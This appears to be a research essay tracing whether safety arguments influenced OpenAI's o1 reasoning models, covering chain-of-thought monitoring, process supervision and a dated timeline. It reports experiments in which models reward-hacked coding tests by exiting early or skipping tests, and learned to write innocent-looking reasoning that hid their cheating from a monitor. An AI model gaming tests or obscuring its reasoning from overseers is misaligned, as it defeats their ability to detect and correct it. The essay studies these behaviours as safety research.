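Rewarding only the outcome doesn't stop the model from cheating, but it gives the model no incentive to hide it. When cheating that the monitor detects is penalized, open cheating earns less reward than honesty, and hidden cheating earns the most. A larger penalty would not change this, because it would still apply only to cheating that shows up in the text the monitor reads.

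Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested both halves of this argument at OpenAI. They first had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, monitor a model in training that was more capable than o1 and o3-mini. The new model had found two ways to cheat on nearly every coding task: quitting the program before all the tests had run, or raising an error that made the testing software skip them. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the chain of thought. The gap was widest for quitting early, at 40% versus 93%.

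Baker and colleagues then trained a less capable model with the monitor's verdict included in its reward. With a little of this training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. With more, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. The early improvement makes sense because models learn from human writing, and people who write that they will skip a few tests usually do. Penalising the thought therefore discourages the act until the model learns to cheat without writing that it will. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly worse or more expensive models, in return for chains of thought they can trust.

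These results support OpenAI's decision, but they came out six months after o1-preview, so they aren't evidence of what persuaded anyone to make it. They also don't show that an unsupervised chain of thought is complete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions containing hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and R1 39% of the time. Pachocki acknowledges this kind of limit. He thinks monitoring may reveal what a model needs written reasoning to do, but not tendencies it can act on without writing anything down.

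### From grading the steps to leaving them alone

In 2022 and 2023, several prominent safety publications gave nearly the opposite advice. Lightman and colleagues called process supervision inherently safer because "it directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". Anthropic wrote in its 2023 statement on AI safety that limiting training to process-oriented learning might be the simplest way to deal with many problems. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that directly rewarding a chain of thought for looking aligned could teach a model to hide its intentions. Bowen Baker had also co-written the Lightman paper, and both papers came from OpenAI.

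The 2025 results undermine the 2023 paper's safety argument, which was about aligned reasoning in general, but the papers do not flatly contradict each other. Checking whether each line of algebra follows from the one before is a different task from monitoring for plans to cheat. The 2023 experiments also used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

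Events after o1 also made the older advice less attractive. Training on outcomes produced better models, and their reasoning stayed mostly readable, although advocates of process supervision had expected it to become opaque. The models cheated a good deal, but their reasoning often made this explicit. By March 2025, the blogger thezvi was arguing in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train against the chain of thought.

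Some safety researchers had held this view all along. Rohin Shah remembered many people at OpenAI wanting outcome-based training for safety reasons. He also recalled arguing about it with Daniel Kokotajlo, but had forgotten whether Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by then. The published advice may therefore have changed more than opinions at OpenAI did.

The change in advice matters because OpenAI says it followed the later version. If it left o1's reasoning ungraded for safety reasons, it rejected what Ought and others had asked for, and their influence through step supervision must have been small. Suppose there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would describe its training this way if step supervision had shaped o1, and a 40% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, which would lower a 20% prior probability that step supervision shaped o1 to about 6%.

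I would not go much lower than that, because the rule OpenAI announced in 2024 was narrower than the one Pachocki described later. In the launch post, OpenAI ruled out training policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought, but not rewarding steps for being mathematically correct. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had since "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process", which would exclude such rewards too, but he was describing an aspiration, and mainly for models after o1-preview.

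The safety section of the launch post seems to conflict with the post's own rule, because OpenAI said there that it had integrated its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought and taught the model to reason about them. Its December 2024 paper on this method, which it called deliberative alignment, explains how both could be true. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate chains of thought that discussed its safety rules. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it hid the chain of thought from the model that judged the answers, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. OpenAI therefore used imitation to shape how its models reasoned about safety, while trying not to reward the reasoning itself.

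A step scorer might still have contributed to o1's results. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it made 64 attempts and OpenAI took the most common answer. It reached 93% when a "learned scoring function" chose among 1,000 attempts. Lightman and colleagues had also used their step scorer to choose among many attempts. OpenAI did not say whether the new scorer graded steps or whole solutions. Neither would have broken its rule, because the scorer was choosing among finished answers.

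### Where the idea came from

People outside OpenAI wrote about monitoring the chain of thought before the company had a reasoning model. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, who later led research at Anthropic on whether chains of thought are faithful, proposed keeping a model's reasoning in text that people can oversee. For models already in use, she suggested what was effectively chain-of-thought monitoring, with automated tools that scan the reasoning for elements overseers don't approve of. Someone from Ought commented that her proposal was similar to Ought's own approach of supervising process, so the two seemed compatible in 2022. In 2023 Silen Naihin and colleagues tried monitoring on AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks by itself. Their monitor was better at catching unsafe code when it read the agent's written thoughts as well as its actions.

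These proposals came first, but that is little evidence that they influenced OpenAI. The idea occurs naturally to anyone who reads a model's chain of thought, as Lightman and his colleagues did while building o1. He told Sequoia Capital that one of the cool things about the result was being able to look at the chains of thought and "poke around at how the model is thinking". Capabilities researchers had also made the point. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting. They wanted better performance, but noted that a chain of thought offered "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". Wei later joined OpenAI and became one of o1's foundational contributors, so the observation could have reached the project without coming from the safety community.

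Kokotajlo is a more plausible influence on o1 than Lanham, because he worked at OpenAI until 2024 and cared about keeping chains of thought faithful. But Shah's recollection shows only that the two of them discussed how to train models. Nobody has said publicly that Kokotajlo persuaded the people who designed o1. Pachocki names no source for the idea and wrote only that "we understood the potential significance" of monitoring while developing reasoning models.

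The July 2025 position paper *Chain of thought monitorability* came out after o1, and its authors include Pachocki and Baker of OpenAI. They were recommending what OpenAI says it was already doing, so treating the paper as outside pressure on the company would get the direction of influence at least partly backwards.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), the paper's lead author, also said it was luck that models reason in natural language. This is compatible with Pachocki's account. Training on human text made the reasoning readable to begin with, without any advocate having to ask for it. OpenAI claims credit for deciding not to spoil that readability.

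The originators were therefore most likely people inside OpenAI, whether or not they had read Lanham. Their arguments still count as safety advocacy, since Pachocki defended a design choice on safety grounds. But this would be a different kind of influence from RLHF, which safety researchers developed for years before a product team adopted it. Here, o1's developers seem to have noticed a safety benefit in something they were building for other reasons.

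### Whether the design would have been different

OpenAI's stated motive shows that safety was among its reasons, but its other reasons might have been enough on their own. Wanting to stop competitors from copying the model could explain why OpenAI hid the chain of thought. The cost of grading steps could explain why OpenAI left it unsupervised, since DeepSeek dropped step grading for practical reasons.

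OpenAI did not have to hide the text, however, since DeepSeek and Anthropic both let users read their models' chains of thought. Suppose there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would mention monitoring on launch day if safety made the difference. If OpenAI would have made the same choices anyway, the chance might still be 60%, because its safety staff would have noticed the benefit. The mention would then be 1.5 times as likely if safety made the difference. For the weaker claim that safety was one of the reasons, I would put the ratio at 4 or 5, because a company with no interest in monitoring would have been unlikely both to mention it and to have started experimenting with it.

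Neither number applies to OpenAI's decision to invest in the models. Pachocki wrote that monitoring influenced their "design", and none of the four statements attributes the investment to monitoring. The accounts of why the company invested are about performance. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he joined OpenAI wanting to apply to language models what had worked in games, where a system plays much better if it thinks for longer. He said that many of OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work, and kept investing after early setbacks. Lightman's account of the funding was also about results.

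Pachocki also describes the causation in reverse, writing in 2026 that advances in reasoning models had enabled chain-of-thought monitoring. The increased investment he announced in July 2025 was in research on training models to stay interpretable, which has a much smaller budget than training reasoning models. OpenAI's leaders may have been more willing to fund reasoning models because they expected them to be easier to monitor, but nobody involved has said so.

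The advice to leave the chain of thought alone may have raised costs, if it affected them at all. Baker and colleagues found that a small amount of training against a monitor made a model more capable, so a company that follows the advice gives up that gain. The company also gives up some ways of saving money by shortening the reasoning, if shorter reasoning would leave a monitor less to read.

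## What the order of events from 2021 to 2024 can and cannot show

No one involved has said publicly that safety arguments persuaded OpenAI to invest in reasoning models, though the timing of events can suggest it. OpenAI published its step-supervision paper, which argued for a safer way to train models, on 31 May 2023. At about the same time, the company got the results that led to o1. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that in mid-2023, in a research project called RLSlow, he and his colleagues first felt confident that they could scale up the training of reasoning models.

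Outsiders know much of this history only from recollections and leaks. Noam Brown gave one of the fullest recollections in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. The Information and Reuters relied on unnamed sources when they reported on unreleased work in November 2023. The last column of the table separates what people published at the time from later recollections and press reports.

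| Date | Event | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI release a verifier, a model that scores solutions to school word problems | Published at the time |
| 2021 | Sutskever starts GPT-Zero, a project on giving language models more time and computing power to answer | Press report, November 2023 |
| Late 2021 | Sutskever tells Brown that getting language models to reason may not be so hard | Stated later by Brown, June 2025 |
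| April 2022 | Ought publishes its essay on supervising process | Published at the time |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | Stated later by OpenAI, March 2023 |
| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes "Let's Verify Step by Step" | Published at the time |
| Mid-2023 | RLSlow produces its first convincing results | Stated later by Pachocki, September 2026 |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team | Published at the time |
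| October or November 2023 | Brown becomes convinced that reasoning models will work | Stated later by Brown, June 2025 |
| November 2023 | The Information and Reuters report on Q* | Press report |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Published at the time |

GPT-Zero is the least certain entry. Latent Space's hosts say the project is not well known or confirmed. When they asked Brown about Sutskever's early attempt, he didn't use the name GPT-Zero, but he said that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had been working on reinforcement learning in late 2021 and that he thought they'd had some success. Brown, who took part in the later work, therefore supports the substance of the press report on the record.

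Pachocki's date is first-hand, but he gave it three years later and didn't specify the month. He also didn't say whether RLSlow was the project that the press called Q*. Brown says he became convinced some months after the date Pachocki gave. The two accounts don't conflict, because Brown only joined OpenAI in mid-2023 and people need different amounts of evidence.

### From the calendar to a cause

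A publication date marks when outsiders learned of the work, but insiders may have known about it long before. Lightman and colleagues gathered a million step labels over ten rounds, which must have taken months, so other people at OpenAI could have known their results well before May 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, and the RLSlow results stayed private for far longer.

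These delays change the apparent order of events. o1 came out 15 months after the step-supervision paper, long enough for the paper to have inspired it. But if Pachocki is right, the first convincing results came within a few weeks of the paper. The published paper could hardly have inspired an experiment that was already producing results, so any influence would have to come from the private work behind it.

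Two commentators show how easily publication dates mislead. In late 2023, Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* noted that OpenAI was still paying people to check solutions as of its May 2023 paper, and argued that any breakthrough in automatic checking must have come in the few months since. But that paper describes one team's work before May, and another team could have been further ahead. Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, offered a guess, based on public papers, that Q\* combined process reward models with Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores several branching lines of reasoning. Both methods had appeared in print that May.

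Brown gave a simpler account of the work on o1. He told Sequoia Capital that the team had discussed at length how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. Then, as a baseline, they had it think for longer, and these abilities emerged, he said. OpenAI has not published its training method, so Lambert may have been partly right.

A second mistake is to overlook a common cause. The solver and the main scorer in the step-supervision paper both came from GPT-4. Brown thinks extra thinking only helps a model that is already fairly capable, which is partly why reasoning models appeared when they did. He told Latent Space that the same approach on GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing. If GPT-4 was the first model good enough for several methods, they would all have started to work within a year or so of August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it. Tree of Thoughts, which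 researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind also tested on GPT-4, fits this pattern. The step scorer and the reinforcement learning results could have arrived close together even if neither contributed to the other.

Brown did not say that GPT-4 was strictly necessary, and he thought reasoning models could have come earlier. The podcast's hosts suggest that OpenAI needed both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though they admit nobody has tested this. The dates are evidence against needing GPT-4o, because OpenAI released it in May 2024, long after the RLSlow results.

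The third mistake is to reverse cause and effect, because a result in reasoning can prompt safety work. Pachocki, who was helping to build these models, describes something like this when he says the RLSlow results made him worry. That night, he and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people.

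Sutskever, who reportedly led the work on Q* before co-leading the Superalignment team, may have reacted in the same way. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute reasoned that the breakthrough probably came earlier in 2023 and led to the creation of the team. But this guess also relies on the order of events, so it has the same weakness as the theory that safety work led to the breakthrough. Only Sutskever or someone he confided in could say what worried him.

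OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 with a plan to build an automated researcher that would help with alignment, but it had described much the same plan in August 2022. The RLSlow results therefore did not supply the idea, though they may have made the work seem more urgent or helped the team win its promise of computing power.

In November 2023, Reuters cited sources who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters did not see the letter, and a person familiar with the matter told The Verge, in *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023), that the board never received one and that research progress played no part in the firing. If the letter exists, it is a case of a reasoning result prompting a safety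 warning, but the conflicting accounts make it weak evidence.

The fourth mistake is to choose the starting point after seeing the result. Safety advocacy could be dated from Ought's essay in 2022, which came after OpenAI had begun to work on reasoning, or from Christiano's proposals around 2018. The 2018 date is earlier than GPT-3, the verifier paper and everything else in the table, so advocacy would have come first whatever OpenAI went on to build. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Why I strong-downvoted* described the same mistake with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, saying that once DeepMind had invented its training method, everyone could name a dozen earlier papers that it supposedly drew on.

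We can estimate how often a safety publication would happen to precede a breakthrough. Between November 2020 and May 2023, at least five publications made some version of the safety case for supervising or reading a model's reasoning. They were two by DeepMind researchers, Ought's essay, Tamera Lanham's proposal and OpenAI's step-supervision paper. That is about one every six months. If such publications appear at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the year before any given date is:

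1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

Even if influence guaranteed a safety publication in the year before the breakthrough, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.86, or about 1.2, because there is an 86% chance of finding one without influence. For a three-month window, that chance falls to 39% and the ratio could be as high as 2.5. But the higher ratio applies only if we chose the window before looking at the dates and influence always works that fast.

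### The route through games

The same dates also fit another history, which begins with game-playing programs. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate which side was ahead. Before each move, it used both to play out thousands of possible continuations. Brown told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the top human players if it had to move instantly. He had seen the same effect in his own research on poker and the board game Diplomacy, where he told Latent Space that letting a system think before acting could help as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger.

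OpenAI's verifier paper was an early version of this idea for language models. One model wrote 100 solutions to a problem, the verifier scored them, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. Understanding AI reports that a small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without a verifier, and compares the pair to AlphaGo's two networks. OpenAI had therefore published evidence that test-time compute could substitute for size several months before Ought's essay.

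Some of the people involved had also worked on games. Sutskever had co-written DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, and The Information reported that the name GPT-Zero referred to AlphaZero. Pachocki had led work on OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 largely by playing against itself. Judged by the same standard as shared authorship, this is weak evidence. Many AI researchers of that generation worked on games, because reinforcement learning was, in Brown's words, "the hot thing" between about 2015 and 2019.

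Brown's own path gives better evidence. In late 2021, while Brown worked at Meta, Sutskever asked him over a meal when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown thought it was far off, because language models lacked a general way to reason and he expected scaling them up to become unaffordable before it made up for that. Sutskever agreed that something was missing, but thought it might not be so hard to find. Brown did not know that people at OpenAI were already looking for it.

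When Brown joined OpenAI in mid-2023, he announced that he would try to make the methods from his work on poker and Diplomacy "truly general". He accepted that answers might cost 1,000 times as much to produce, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. He wrote this publicly more than a year before o1 came out, so he could not have invented the motive to suit the product. For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper is good evidence of a safety motive for RLHF. Nobody has produced a comparable statement from 2022 or 2023 that gives safety as the reason for building a reasoning model.

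The behaviour that convinced OpenAI's researchers also looks more like game search than step supervision. Understanding AI gives the example of asking GPT-4 to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables when some of them refuse to sit together. GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly, but then three of the remaining guests would not sit with one another and only two tables were left. No single step was wrong, so a grader checking each step would have found no mistakes. GPT-4 needed to go back and try another arrangement, as a search program does when a line of play fails.

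Lightman and Brown both say they became convinced when they saw a model backtrack, but the scorer published in the step-supervision paper would have discouraged backtracking. It multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution that made a mistake and then corrected it kept the low score from the mistake. A different scoring rule could have avoided this, and OpenAI may have used one.

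Safety researchers also had some contact with the work on games. Brown helped build Cicero, the Diplomacy program Meta announced in late 2022. Cicero first planned its moves and then used those plans to steer what its language model wrote to other players, so people could see what it was trying to do. According to Latent Space, many safety researchers told Brown that this might be a good way to make such systems safe. Their praise came after he had designed the system, and years after he had seen how much search helped in poker, so it can't have given him the idea. It may have encouraged him to continue, but he did not say so.

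### How OpenAI decided to spend the money

Brown remembered OpenAI's leaders investing through setbacks, while Lightman told TechCrunch that the company backed o1 once researchers had results to show. They are probably describing different stages. Exploratory work such as GPT-Zero needed patient leaders, and the large commitment came after the results.

TechCrunch's reporting supports Lightman's account of the large commitment. Building o1 took people and computer chips away from other work. OpenAI's researchers had always had to negotiate with its leaders for these, and a breakthrough was the surest way to get them. Some former employees said that OpenAI could put o1 ahead of other projects because it cared more about building the most intelligent model than about products. Brown told Latent Space that the signs improved gradually until he found them conclusive in October or November 2023.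 He credited OpenAI with recognising them and investing heavily.

OpenAI also had ample commercial reason to fund this work, apart from any concern for safety. Brown said that many researchers there valued reasoning and reinforcement learning mainly as a way to get more from limited data, because they expected to run out of data before they ran out of computing power. The Information's sources had said something similar in 2023, when they described a breakthrough that let OpenAI train on computer-generated data.

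These accounts leave room for other motives, because the evidence didn't convince everyone who saw it. Brown recalled a colleague who left for a competing laboratory after OpenAI had made its discovery but before it announced o1. The colleague had thought OpenAI was making too much of the new models. When o1 came out, the competitor redirected its whole research programme towards such models. OpenAI's leaders saw more promise in the same results, and nobody has published what they told one another when they decided to pay for the next stage. One of them could have been reassured that people could read the model's reasoning, but the researchers who recall asking for the money describe making their case with results.

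OpenAI promised the Superalignment team computing power for safety reasons, but it was for the team's own research, so the promise isn't evidence that safety concerns raised the budget for reasoning models. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got the promised 20%. If those sources were right, a safety argument was a poor way to obtain computing power at OpenAI, even for a team led by the chief scientist.

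### What the dates rule out

The order of events is most useful for ruling out causes, since a cause has to come before its effect. To rule one out, we need the latest date the effect could have begun and the earliest date the proposed cause could have acted. Publication gives only the latest date for each, so a cause may have acted privately before it was published. The verifier paper shows that OpenAI was working on language models that reason about mathematics by 2021 at the latest. Drafts of Ought's essay circulated before April 2022, but one is unlikely to have reached OpenAI early enough to prompt a paper published in 2021.

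The table applies the test to each way in which safety advocates might have influenced o1. "Yes" means only that the dates allow it.

| Possible influence | Could it have started OpenAI's work on reasoning (by 2021)? | Could it have contributed to the first RLSlow results (mid-2023)? | Could it have affected o1's design (by September 2024)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's early proposals (from about 2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
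| Ought's essay (April 2022) | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind's paper on process and outcome supervision (November 2022) | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's step-supervision project (published May 2023) | No | Yes, through private work | Yes |
| The Superalignment team (July 2023) | No | Very unlikely | Yes |
| The team's verifier paper (July 2024) | No | Very unlikely | Yes |
| The position paper on monitoring (July 2025) | No | No | No |

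The first column is strong evidence against the boldest claim, that reasoning models would not exist without this advocacy. Every publication from 2022 onwards came too late to start OpenAI's work. These publications might have kept OpenAI from abandoning it, but Brown's account of early success followed by steady iteration suggests that the work was going reasonably well.

The middle column leaves the claim about speed open. Ought's essay, DeepMind's experiment and OpenAI's step labels all existed in some form before mid-2023, and any of them could have saved the RLSlow researchers time. The Superalignment team is a poor candidate, because OpenAI announced it at about the time of the results. The dates don't rule out its leaders, though, because they were already at the company and Sutskever was already working on reasoning.

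The dates rule out almost no explanation of o1's design. More than a year passed between the first results and the release, so OpenAI could have heard every argument in the table except the one in the 2025 position paper. It could also have thought of monitoring by itself, as Pachocki's account suggests.

Christiano's early proposals pass all three tests, mainly because they are so old. He worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021, the year of GPT-Zero and the verifier paper, and Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote that paper, later joined the research organisation Christiano founded. His ideas were certainly available to the people who began this work. Only a citation, a document or a recollection from one of those people could show whether they used his ideas.
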